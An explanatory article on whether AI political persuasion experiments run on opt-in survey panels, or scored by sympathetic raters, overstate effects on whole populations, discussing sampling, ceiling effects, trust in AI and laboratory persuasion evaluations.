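# Do AI persuasion studies with sympathetic raters overstate effects on the whole population?

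## How AI persuasion is measured, and on whom

Researchers use persuasion evaluations to measure how much large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) change what people think or do. In these tests, people read a message from a model or talk with one, then report their opinions or judge how persuasive the message was. Much of this work is about politics, because researchers worry that a party, government or fringe movement could use LLMs to reach very large numbers of people and sway public opinion.

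Participants in these studies are seldom representative of their country's population. Typically they have signed up to a website that pays people to answer surveys, then agreed to take a particular one, sometimes after reading that it may involve a chat with an AI. They may well be more willing than the general population to listen to a chatbot. Whether this makes the reported effects too large for the whole population depends on how the experiments work and who is left out at each stage.

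### One experiment, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on adults in the United Kingdom, run between December 2024 and May 2025 with 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Later studies use a similar design.

The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take paid surveys. They read in a consent form that the study might involve conversation with an AI model. They also took a short writing test, in which they described one thing they would change about the world, and anyone whose answer GPT-4 marked as incoherent could not continue. The rest gave their age, education and politics, and rated on a 0–100 scale how far they trusted "new AI technologies like ChatGPT".

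Each participant then received one issue at random, such as the proposal that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant answered three questions about the proposal on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" item so that 100 always meant full agreement with the proposal. The participant also wrote down the reasons for their view.

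Participants were then randomly assigned to have a conversation with a model, read a single 200-word message from a model, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the conversation group, the model was instructed to persuade the participant to support the proposal without mentioning that goal. Conversations had to last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

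The effect is the average second answer in the conversation group minus the average second answer in the control group. The researchers also adjust for the first answers, which makes the estimate more precise. The control group is needed because people's answers can change without any persuasion, for instance because they have just had to write out their reasons. If the average goes from 50 to 60 in the conversation group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is nine points, because one of the ten points would have appeared anyway.

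Real figures are about that size. In the first experiment, among participants who came back a month later, a conversation with GPT-4o immediately moved opinion by 8.8 points, and 3.2 points of that remained when they returned.

Studies give their control groups different tasks, which changes what the measured effect includes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. An effect measured against a blank page includes any effect of simply chatting with a machine. *DeliberationBench* (2026) removes that part by having the control group, a quarter of participants, chat with the chatbot about travel while the rest discussed a policy issue with it. The study did this because half of the topics concerned relations between chatbots and people, and merely using a chatbot might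 change someone's views on those.

Most studies measure only reported attitudes, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also counted how many people signed a petition.

### Participants and raters

From here on, a participant is a person whose own attitude researchers measure after exposure to a message, and usually before it too. A rater is a person or model that judges how persuasive a message is, whether or not the message persuades the rater.

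The same person can report their own opinion and rate the arguments they heard within ten minutes. After giving their second answers, the British participants also scored the statement "My conversation partner made strong arguments" from 0 to 100. Someone could score it 90 without having changed their view on net zero at all.

Summaries of the field sometimes mix the two kinds of evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve estimates from seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. Ten of the estimates are based on what participants thought, intended or did. The other two, both from a study of pro-vaccination messages, are based on ratings of "perceived message effectiveness", which Hölbling and colleagues warn may overstate real persuasion. All seven studies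 recruited participants through online services, five through Prolific, one through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and one through Lucid.

### What random assignment settles

Random assignment makes groups alike, on average, in every respect that existed beforehand, including traits researchers can check, such as age and party, and those they mostly cannot, such as stubbornness or boredom. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 participants to three groups, whose average attitudes before the conversation were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a 0–100 scale. With starting points that close, a large gap afterwards has to come from what happened in between. But as the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright point out in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2016), randomization does not equalize everything except the treatment,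 and any single experiment keeps some chance differences between groups.

Deaton and Cartwright also warn, more importantly here, that a trial's estimate applies to its sample, which is usually a selected one, and that anyone who wants to extend it to a wider population needs to justify doing so. Random assignment happens only after people have entered the study. If every participant adores chatbots, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but only as a comparison among chatbot enthusiasts.

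EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Sampling* explains that researchers can rarely measure everyone they want to know about, so they select some people, and in random sampling they select them by chance. In *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, Imai, King and Stuart (2008) split an experiment's error into a part that comes from who is in the sample and a part that comes from imbalance between the groups. On average, random sampling removes the first part and random assignment removes the second. An experiment on Prolific volunteers uses random assignment but not random sampling.

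A result from an unrepresentative sample can still hold for other people. Imai and colleagues give the example of a trial at the US National Institutes of Health that randomly assigned 237 women with breast cancer to mastectomy or breast-conserving surgery. The women had all agreed to take part and were able to travel for follow-up visits, so they were not typical patients. But when the US General Accounting Office examined the records of women treated in ordinary practices, it found that the results of the randomized trials also held for them.

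Persuasion researchers have less reason than surgical researchers to assume that volunteers respond like everyone else. Willingness to discuss politics with an AI for a small fee could easily be related to how far the discussion changes a person's mind, whereas willingness to join a trial has no obvious connection with how a tumour responds to surgery.

### Where people drop out of view

Between a country and a published estimate there are several points at which people disappear. In the British experiments they run as follows.

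1. **The population.** There are more than 50 million adults in the UK.
2. **Panel members.** Only people with a Prolific account could take part.
3. **People who accept this study.** Across the three experiments 42,357 different people took part. The headline figure of 76,977 participants counts participations, so a person who joined two of the experiments appears in it twice.
4. **People who finish.** Between 1.7% and 3.5% left after random assignment without giving a second answer.
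5. **People who answer a follow-up.** The one-month results describe only those who came back.

Participants who drop out before random assignment change whom the result describes, and those who drop out afterwards can also bias the comparison between groups. If people who dislike the chatbot's arguments quit halfway while similar people in the control group finish, the two groups no longer match. Hackenburg and colleagues found some sign that drop-out differed between conditions, so they repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had not changed their mind. The estimate for GPT-4o in the first experiment fell from 8.43 to 8.15 points, which is too little to worry about.

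No such check exists for the early stages, because it requires at least a first answer, which people who quit halfway have given but people who never opened a Prolific account have not. This is a problem because nearly everybody drops out at stages 2 and 3, and fewer than one British adult in a thousand is in the data.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A message's effect on a person is the opinion they would report after receiving it minus the opinion they would report without it. Researchers can't observe both opinions for the same person at the same moment, so they average over a group of people, and the choice of group matters a great deal.

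The *sample effect* is the average change a message causes among the people studied. The *population effect* is the average change the same message would cause if everyone in a named population received it. Imai and colleagues call these the sample and population average treatment effects. The *population-wide shift* is the change in the population's average opinion after accounting for how few people the message reaches.

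In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 would volunteer for a study. Researchers test these volunteers and find that a conversation with an AI moves them by 10 points on average. Later, a campaign offers the same conversation to the whole town, and 40 people have it, a fair mix of volunteers and non-volunteers. The table gives the three effects under different assumptions about the 900 untested people.

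| Average effect among the 900 non-volunteers | Sample effect | Population effect | Population-wide shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| 10 points | 10 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 12 points | 10 | 11.8 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the population effect is the average over the whole town: (100 × 10 + 900 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.5 points. The shift is that average multiplied by the share of adults who had the conversation, 4%.

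The study reports 10 in every row. It is nearly double the truth in the first, exactly right in the second and somewhat low in the third, and nothing in the volunteers' own answers tells the researchers which row they are in. An estimate overstates the population effect only if the people studied respond more strongly than the people outside the study. (The size of the error is the difference between those two responses multiplied by the share of the population outside, and with a British survey that share is practically the whole country.)

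A panel's members can be younger, more left-wing and fonder of technology than the country as a whole and still move by the same number of points when a chatbot argues with them. Hackenburg and colleagues say openly that they used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, and that it did not represent the UK population. This alone does not show that their figures are too high, which could only be settled by evidence on how different kinds of people respond.

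The last column shows a separate problem. Even a perfect estimate of the population effect would be a bad forecast of public opinion, because most people will never have the conversation. In the first row, the choice of volunteers inflates the estimated population effect by a factor of about two, and treating the population effect as a forecast would overstate the change in public opinion by a factor of 25. Critics who say that persuasion studies exaggerate sometimes mean the first error and sometimes the second, but representative recruitment fixes only the first.

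The word "sympathetic" is also ambiguous. It can describe people who already agree with the message, people who think well of AI, or people who are willing to be persuaded, and these do not all bias a result the same way. Someone whose support for net zero starts at 95 out of 100 can rise only five points, so an audience full of supporters tends to make a message look weak. People who trust AI or are open to persuasion could plausibly make it look strong. Some studies allow part of this to be checked. Like the British experiments and *DeliberationBench*, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) asks participants about their trust in AI before the conversation starts, so readers can compare how far trusting and distrustful participants move.

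## Three kinds of sympathetic audience and the direction of each bias

Participants can agree with the message, have goodwill towards the AI or be open to persuasion. In a study where an AI argues for net zero, a retired teacher might strongly support net zero and enjoy having her mind changed, but distrust every chatbot. Other participants will combine these traits differently, so the bias from each trait has to be worked out separately.

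### The size and sign of the bias

The errors in the hypothetical town of 1,000 adults follow a general formula. If a share *p* of a population would take part in a study, and a message would move these people by *t1* points on average and everyone else by *t0*, the sample effect exceeds the population effect by

t1 − [p × t1 + (1 − p) × t0] = (1 − p) × (t1 − t0)

Researchers cannot measure t0, but they can compare participants who differ in some trait. If they also know how common the trait is in the population, they can calculate how much error an imbalance in that trait would cause. Here are two invented examples.

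The first kind of sympathetic audience already agrees with the message. If 40% of a population supports a policy, and a message moves supporters by 1 point and everyone else by 4, the population effect is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 points. In a study where 80% of participants are supporters, the measured effect would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 points, which understates the population effect by 1.2 points.

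In the second example, 30% of people trust AI and move by 5 points, while the other 70% move by 2. The population effect is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 points. In a study where 70% of participants trust AI, the measured effect is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 points, which overstates the population effect by 1.2 points.

Each error equals the surplus of supporters, or of people who trust AI, in the sample multiplied by the difference between how far they and other people move, which gives 0.4 × (1 − 4) = −1.2 for agreement and 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2 for trust. This is equivalent to the earlier formula but easier to use. If a tenth of the first population took part, the remaining nine-tenths would contain fewer supporters and would move by 2.93 points, and the earlier formula would also give 0.9 × (1.6 − 2.93) = −1.2. The calculation assumes that supporters who join a study respond like supporters who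 don't, and likewise for people who trust AI. Weighting, the usual correction, relies on the same assumption.

An online panel could easily contain too many supporters of a policy and too many people who trust AI. If the two effects add up without interacting, the errors in these examples would cancel, and the study's estimate would be correct by chance.

People who are willing to be persuaded change their views more, almost by definition, so a study with a larger share of them than the whole population will overestimate the effect. It is hard to tell whether a study has this problem, because willingness to be persuaded is much harder to measure than support for a policy or trust in AI.

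### Supporters and the top of the scale

The first example rests on the assumption that supporters change their answers less than other people do. One reason to expect this is the *ceiling effect*, which means that answers near the end of the scale have little room to move. Another is that supporters have probably heard the arguments before. The two reasons are hard to tell apart because even a very strong new argument can barely raise an answer that is already near the top.

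Some of the best evidence on this comes from four experiments in three countries, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In the first, before the 2024 US presidential election, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and named either the policy issue or the personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, and rated their preference again.

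The second experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The other two took place around the 2025 elections in Canada, where the AI argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and Poland, where it argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The table gives the main results on 0–100 scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Difference in points |
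|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Trump AI against pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents of the measure | 99 | AI against control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, people without extreme views | 193 | AI arguing for "yes" against AI arguing for "no" | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters of the measure | 209 | AI against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |
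| Canadian election | 1,530 | Pro-Poilievre AI against pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish election | 2,118 | Pro-Nawrocki AI against pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for an AI with the researchers' standard instructions. The gap was smaller among participants whose AI had to avoid facts and evidence, at about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

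In the three elections, both groups talked to a persuasive AI, and the two AIs argued in opposite directions, so the difference between the groups is the sum of both effects. The American figure of 2.9 therefore means a conversation moved opinion by about 1.4 points on average. By the same reasoning, a conversation moved opinion by about 5 points in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the paper's referees, puts the gain for the favoured candidate at around 2–3 points, which is closer to the American gap between the two groups than to the effect of one conversation.

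In the American experiment, as Vargiu and Nai point out, the AI changed preferences most among people who opposed its candidate. The same happened in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai also report a similar pattern in the British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, where the most persuasive version of the AI moved opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, but by 26 among participants who initially disagreed. A campaign that tested its chatbot mostly on its own supporters would therefore probably underestimate how persuasive the chatbot is.

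However, this is only true of preferences. Lin and colleagues also asked American participants how likely they were to vote. The AI had instructions to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents, and it mainly affected the supporters. The pro-Trump AI raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points among Trump supporters, and the pro-Harris AI raised it by 2.4 points among Harris supporters. Neither clearly changed it among the other candidate's supporters. A sample full of supporters would overstate the effect on turnout while understating the effect on preferences.

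A third question, how participants would vote if the election were held today, combines the two. The pro-Harris AI increased Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points and the pro-Trump AI increased Trump's by 1.4. Neither gain differed detectably between supporters and opponents, so a sample with too many supporters might cause little bias on this measure.

The turnout question also shows a ceiling effect. At least half of the participants on each side rated their likelihood of voting at 100 from the start. Among Trump supporters who started at 100, the difference between the two AIs was only 0.8 points, compared with 4.0 among those who started lower. For Harris supporters, the figures were 0.5 and 5.2.

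People who start at the top of the scale can appear to move away from the position a message argues for. Someone who answers 100 the first time can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, so the group's average tends to fall the second time even if nobody has changed their mind, an effect called regression to the mean. After an AI urged Canadian Carney supporters to vote for him, support fell by 1.2 points among those who began at 100 and rose by 5.4 points among those who began lower. A researcher who compared only the first and second answers of committed supporters might conclude that the message had backfired.

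In Massachusetts, the researchers avoided the problem by giving people with extreme views either an AI that argued against their position or a control task. Strong opponents of legalisation became 14.8 points more favourable, while strong supporters became only 5.6 points less favourable. Both groups had room to move across most of the scale, so the ceiling can't explain the difference. Perhaps the case for legalisation was newer to people than the case against it. However, the 14.8-point figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 99 opponents.

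### When the AI argues for both sides

Having an AI argue for each candidate also protects the main results from an imbalance between the parties. In Canada, 938 participants favoured Carney and 592 favoured Poilievre. This audience was friendly to the pro-Carney AI, whose effect is therefore understated, and hostile to the pro-Poilievre AI, whose effect is overstated. These errors largely cancel when the two effects are added together.

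In the United States, the gap between the two AIs changed by only 0.8 points for each standard deviation of initial preference. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues could not distinguish the change from zero. Recruiting more Harris voters or more Trump voters would therefore have made little difference to the 2.9-point estimate. The balance of supporters and opponents matters more when an AI argues for only one side, as in the British experiments.

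This protects only against bias from agreement with the message. If every participant has unusually high trust in AI, both AIs look too persuasive, and adding their effects also adds the errors.

### An experiment on opponents only

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) analysed only people who disagreed with the AI. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis left out anyone who believed no conspiracy theory or rated their own below 50.

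A random 60% of participants then had a three-round conversation with the AI, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory, starting from the evidence they had given for it. The rest, the control group, talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

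These figures come from the original article. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues issued a correction that lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 and left the overall reduction in belief at about 20%.

Whether an audience made up entirely of opponents inflates the result depends on the population in question. Leaving out non-believers causes no error if the population is Americans who believe a conspiracy theory, but quoting 16.8 points as the effect on Americans in general is a large overstatement. In the first experiment, 72% of those who completed the opening questions qualified as believers. Assuming the AI would not have moved the other 28%, the average over everybody would be 0.72 × 16.8, or about 12 points. If only half of Americans are believers, the upper end of the earlier estimates Costello and colleagues cite, the average would be 8.4 points.

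Non-believers would probably change their beliefs very little, since they have little belief to lose. Everyone in the first experiment also answered questions about 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. In the group that debated the AI, average belief fell by 3.1 points across all 15 theories, and by 9.4 points across only those that a participant had believed beforehand. Both averages come from the same people after the same conversation, but the first includes many theories that they had already rejected.

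Part of the larger drop was again regression to the mean. Belief in the theories that participants had initially accepted also fell in the control group, by 3.3 points, so the AI accounts for about 6 points of the drop.

However, disagreement does not always make people easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues asked participants how important the conspiracy theory was to their view of the world. The effect shrank as importance rose, to 5.8 points among those who gave the highest rating. They say it is not yet known whether the AI would work on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events. If such people are missing from online panels, the experiments overstate the effect even on believers.

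Studies with too many supporters usually understate an AI's effect on opinions, while studies with too many opponents overstate it only if those opponents can be persuaded.

### Trust in the machine

The evidence on goodwill towards AI gives the most direct support to the worry that friendly audiences inflate effects. It comes from the peer review file that *Nature* published for Lin and colleagues' paper, under the earlier title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. When a referee asked whether some demographic groups were more susceptible, the researchers replied that participants with more trust in AI consistently showed larger effects, and participants with more political involvement showed smaller ones. They found some evidence of smaller effects among older people, and none that gender, education or race made a difference. The AI still had a significant effect on people with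 low trust and on people with high political involvement.

Lin and colleagues found these patterns with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants by their characteristics and looks for splits where the size of the effect differs. The most important characteristic was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland. Because the method searches through many characteristics, it can pick up chance patterns in one sample, and they label the analysis exploratory. The finding about trust in AI is more convincing because trust also turned up in the conspiracy experiments, which had a different topic and different participants.

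Costello and colleagues tested many possible moderators together, including age, education, religiosity, politics, and participants' familiarity with generative AI and use of it. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference, and in both cases more trusting participants changed their beliefs more. Familiarity and use did not consistently matter, so a panel full of heavy ChatGPT users is not necessarily unusually sympathetic to AI.

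For participants with minimal trust in AI, Costello and colleagues estimated reductions in belief of 6.7 to 13.6 points, depending on their other characteristics, with a median of 9.8. The average reduction across their two experiments was roughly 14 points. If nobody outside the study had any trust in AI, the sample would overstate the population effect by about 40%. Many people do trust AI, so the actual error from differences in trust should be smaller.

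That estimate assumes that distrustful people outside the study resemble the distrustful people in it, who had signed up for paid online research and completed half an hour of it. Someone who distrusts AI enough to close the window immediately would presumably move by less than 9.8 points.

These comparisons also don't establish that trust itself causes the difference, because nobody assigned participants to trust AI. People who trust AI may trust most sources of information, which would fit the finding on institutional trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* offers better evidence on cause because it assigned participants to treatments meant to change how they saw ChatGPT, one of which presented it as heavily partisan. ChatGPT then tried to talk participants out of a misconception about economics, and it was less persuasive when they perceived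 it as biased.

People may also feel goodwill toward a particular company or product. As referees, Vargiu and Nai asked Lin and colleagues whether participants knew which model they were talking to, because someone who dislikes Elon Musk would probably react worse to Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, than to another chatbot giving the same information. The same audience could therefore be sympathetic in one experiment and unsympathetic in the next.

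### Willingness to be persuaded

In the peer review file, another referee objects more broadly that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot "may be more open to new arguments", especially on a survey platform where they expect to complete a task. In a real campaign, distraction, cynicism or reluctance might weaken the effect.

Lin and colleagues accepted the point and added to the paper that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI "may show larger effects than those who do not opt in". They also wrote that it would be a major challenge to get voters, particularly the opposition supporters who responded most, to talk to a campaign's chatbot at all.

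The researchers did not estimate how much larger the effects might be, and could not have done so from their data. In Canada and Poland, they recorded characteristics including trust in AI, everyday use of AI, political interest and belief in God, but did not directly measure openness to changing one's mind. Even if they had, they would have learned only how that openness varies among people who opted in.

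Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with participants from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents are relatively inattentive and mostly take non-academic surveys. Belief fell by 11.0 points more than in the control group, a slightly smaller effect than in either main experiment. The effect evidently does not depend on unusually diligent participants. But Lucid's respondents had also agreed to take a survey, so they can't represent people who never would.

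A third referee asked about people who left partway through. If people who dislike the AI are more likely to quit, those who finish will be friendlier to AI than those who started. Lin and colleagues replied that their software did not save unfinished conversations, so they couldn't tell when people had left. Of the 2,457 American participants who completed the questions before the conversation, 2,306 finished the study. Lin and colleagues tested whether drop-out depended on which candidate the AI supported, or on whether the conversation was about policy or personality, and found no sign that it did.

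Equal drop-out in the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups means that the comparison between them is still fair, but it does not answer the referee's question, because both groups could still have lost the people who liked AI least. A direct check would have compared the trust in AI reported at the start by the 151 people who left and the 2,306 who stayed.

The bias formula limits how much dropout could have inflated the result. Of the people who reached the conversation, 94% finished, so 1 − p is 0.06. Even if the AI would have had no effect on those who left, the American result would fall only from 2.9 points to 2.7. The limit is much looser for people who never joined the panel or who passed over the study, because for them 1 − p is close to 1.

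According to Nature Asia's (2025) press summary of the paper, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This could attract people who enjoy an argument, but it could also put participants on their guard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the second possibility among British participants. With no disclosure, the chatbot moved them by 12.6 points. Telling them that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference, but telling them that the AI had instructions to change their opinion, and showing them those instructions, cut the movement to 6.3 points.

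The researchers randomly chose who saw this warning, and it did not detectably increase drop-out, so it must have changed how people responded rather than who responded. If the warning works similarly elsewhere, Lin and colleagues' participants may have been more open than the average voter, but also more guarded than a voter who meets a chatbot that hides its purpose. Their openness would make the AI look more persuasive than it is, and their guardedness would make it look less persuasive. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

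### Persuadable topics are a separate problem

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reported a high figure, 12.6 points, but sympathetic participants don't seem to be the reason. The study used quotas to match the UK population on sex, age and party. Participants' initial support for the policies averaged 50 out of 100, so the sample didn't lean towards support and had plenty of room to move. The policies themselves were unusual, which may better explain the high figure.

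The researchers wanted to know whether disclosure reduces persuasion, so they needed topics on which persuasion happens. They started with 688 policy positions from the British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which had already measured the persuasive effect on each. They ranked the positions by this effect, with small deductions for near-duplicates and for positions that nearly everyone already supported or opposed. From each of 15 policy areas, they took the highest-ranking position that leaned towards Labour, the highest-ranking one that leaned towards the Conservatives, and the two highest-ranking positions that remained. The 60 chosen positions had produced effects of between 10.1 and 21.3 points in the earlier experiments, and even the smallest of these effects was larger than those for about two-thirds of the pool.

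The bias formula applies to topics as well as people. Suppose an AI moves opinion by 13 points on the 60 chosen positions and by 8 points on the other 628 (the second figure is invented). The average over the whole pool is then 8.4 points, and a study of the 60 overstates it by 4.6 points. Recruiting a perfectly representative sample of British adults would not reduce this error, because the missing cases are policies rather than people. The researchers say that their estimate applies to issues on which AI persuasion occurs.

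Letting participants choose the topic can also make an AI look less persuasive. Lin and colleagues had American participants discuss the policy or personal quality they themselves had named as most important. One referee suspected that people hold especially firm opinions on such topics, and the researchers agreed to add that the effects might have been larger if they had assigned the topics.

The choice of election made an even bigger difference. The gap between the two AIs was 2.9 points in the American presidential race and about 10 in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts had little effect. Differences between the countries' participants may also have contributed. But among Massachusetts participants without extreme views, the gap on psychedelic drugs was 22.7 points, nearly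 eight times the figure for the presidential race at around the same time. Differences in trust in AI fall far short of explaining a contrast that large.

A biased choice of topics distorts the results less when a study compares two versions of the same conversation. To check this, the researchers who studied disclosure split their 60 policies into a more persuadable and a less persuadable half. Revealing the AI's intent reduced its persuasive effect by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half and by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half.

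## Judging an argument persuasive and being persuaded by it

In some persuasion evaluations, raters judge how persuasive a message is, but no one measures whether opinions changed. Raters who already agree with the message can make it look more persuasive than it is, although they would make it look less persuasive in a before-and-after test.

Suppose a woman who supports net zero at 95 out of 100 reads an argument for it. She agrees with every line and rates it highly, but her support can rise by at most 5 points, which is a ceiling effect. Her neighbour, who starts at 30, finds the argument one-sided and rates it poorly, but it contains a fact he hadn't heard before, and his support rises to 36. The table extends this example to a whole population, using invented figures.

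| Group | Average rating of the argument (0–100) | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80 | 1 |
| Opponents | 40 | 6 |
| Population, 50% supporters | 60 | 3.5 |
| Sample, 80% supporters | 72 | 2 |

The sample has too many supporters, so its average rating is 12 points too high and its average change is 1.5 points too low.

The example depends on people rating arguments higher when they already agree with the conclusion, which psychologists have repeatedly found they do. Readers have more reason to look for gaps in the reasoning when they reject the conclusion than when they accept it.

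Ratings also depend on who the rater is and which audience they have in mind. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, 195 people viewed messages recommending screening for colorectal cancer. People under 50, who were outside the target audience, gave ratings that were too low. Ratings became too high as the audience named in the question became more abstract, so asking whether a message would persuade "people" may produce a higher score than asking whether it would persuade the rater.

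### How well ratings predict persuasion

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe (2018) checked whether people's ratings of messages predict which of two messages is more effective. He collected 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies. In each study, one group of people rated the messages, and the messages' effects were measured on a separate group. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, or about 88, compared with about 75 expected by chance.

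Other researchers are more optimistic about ratings of effectiveness. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* says that these ratings correlate reasonably well with actual effectiveness. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* argues, partly from two surveys about fear appeals, that judging a message effective helps cause persuasion.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate correlations across people from correlations across messages. Among the readers of message A, those who rate it higher may also change their minds more, and the same may be true of message B. But A could still have an average rating of 70 and an average effect of 3 points, while B has a rating of 60 and an effect of 5. The correlation across readers might only mean that some people are both easily impressed and easily persuaded. Laboratories want to compare messages or models,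 so they need the correlation across messages, which O'Keefe found to be weak.

### OpenAI's raters and the Reddit baseline

Persuasion was one of the dangers OpenAI assessed before releasing its o1 model in 2024. The *o1 system card* (2024) gave the model a "medium" score for persuasion, based partly on a test built from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

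OpenAI collected posts and persuasive replies people had written to them, then had its models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with one reply, from a person or a model, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 such evaluations to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen model reply had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. The probability was roughly 80–90% for o1 and three other models, below the 95% that OpenAI would have called clearly superhuman.

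The original posters, whose opinions were at stake, never saw the models' replies. The evaluators were not asked whether they shared the poster's opinion or whether the reply had changed their own.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that OpenAI based its risk level mainly on perceived persuasiveness, with no experimental evidence that attitudes changed. Citing O'Keefe, they warn that such a test could greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's real influence. They somewhat overstate the case in saying that perceived and actual effectiveness are "rarely correlated", since the two often are correlated across people. Their objection still holds for comparisons between messages.

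Evaluators' prior opinions are probably a smaller problem in this test. The human and AI replies both argued against the original post, so an evaluator who agreed with the post would tend to rate both lower, and the comparison would stay roughly fair. A preference for the fluent, well-organised prose that language models write would bias the comparison, because it would favour only the AI replies.

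The percentile also doesn't measure how much the replies change readers' views. A model whose replies rank above 85% of human ones might shift those views by ten points or by half a point.

OpenAI's other test with people has the same limitation. Participants were asked to imagine seeing two short political messages on social media, written by different models but on the same side of an issue, and to choose the one they found more persuasive. A version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. O'Keefe found that ratings are a weak guide to actual persuasion, so this near tie is very little evidence about which model would change more minds.

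### Anthropic's before-and-after test

Anthropic measured people's own opinions in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. Each argument's score was the average rise in support among the three people who read it.

The test covered 56 claims, two opposing ones on each of 28 topics. Three participants wrote arguments for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Anthropic's models wrote theirs under four sets of instructions, one allowing them to invent facts. The human arguments scored highest, but the gap between them and those by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their original answer or moved up by one point.

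Because the score is a change in support, a sample with too many existing supporters would understate how persuasive the models are. But Anthropic concentrated on issues where few people have fixed views, such as rules for space exploration and the moderation of online content, because it expected opinions on them to be easier to change. If that expectation was right, the results overstate how much similar arguments would change opinions on abortion or immigration. Some of the topics were also about AI, including whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions. On those topics, participants' goodwill towards AI is part of their initial opinion as well as a possible reason to trust the argument.

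The control condition is also weak. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed, which rules out a lot of random clicking. But Anthropic acknowledges that some people may report a larger shift because they think the researchers want one. The control would not reveal this, because few people would deny that water freezes at 0°C to please a researcher, while many might raise their rating of a claim about the governance of space from 4 to 5. A better check would have been a group that answered the same policy questions before and after reading something irrelevant.

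Chen and colleagues accept that Anthropic measured actual persuasion, but they find the design unclear. People who read human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than people who read AI arguments, and Anthropic compared human and AI arguments by their averages across all claims instead of claim by claim. Either problem could distort the comparison between Claude and human writers.

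### What the laboratories have measured since

According to the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI was still using two human persuasion tests when it released its next small reasoning model. It then removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, whose risks it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

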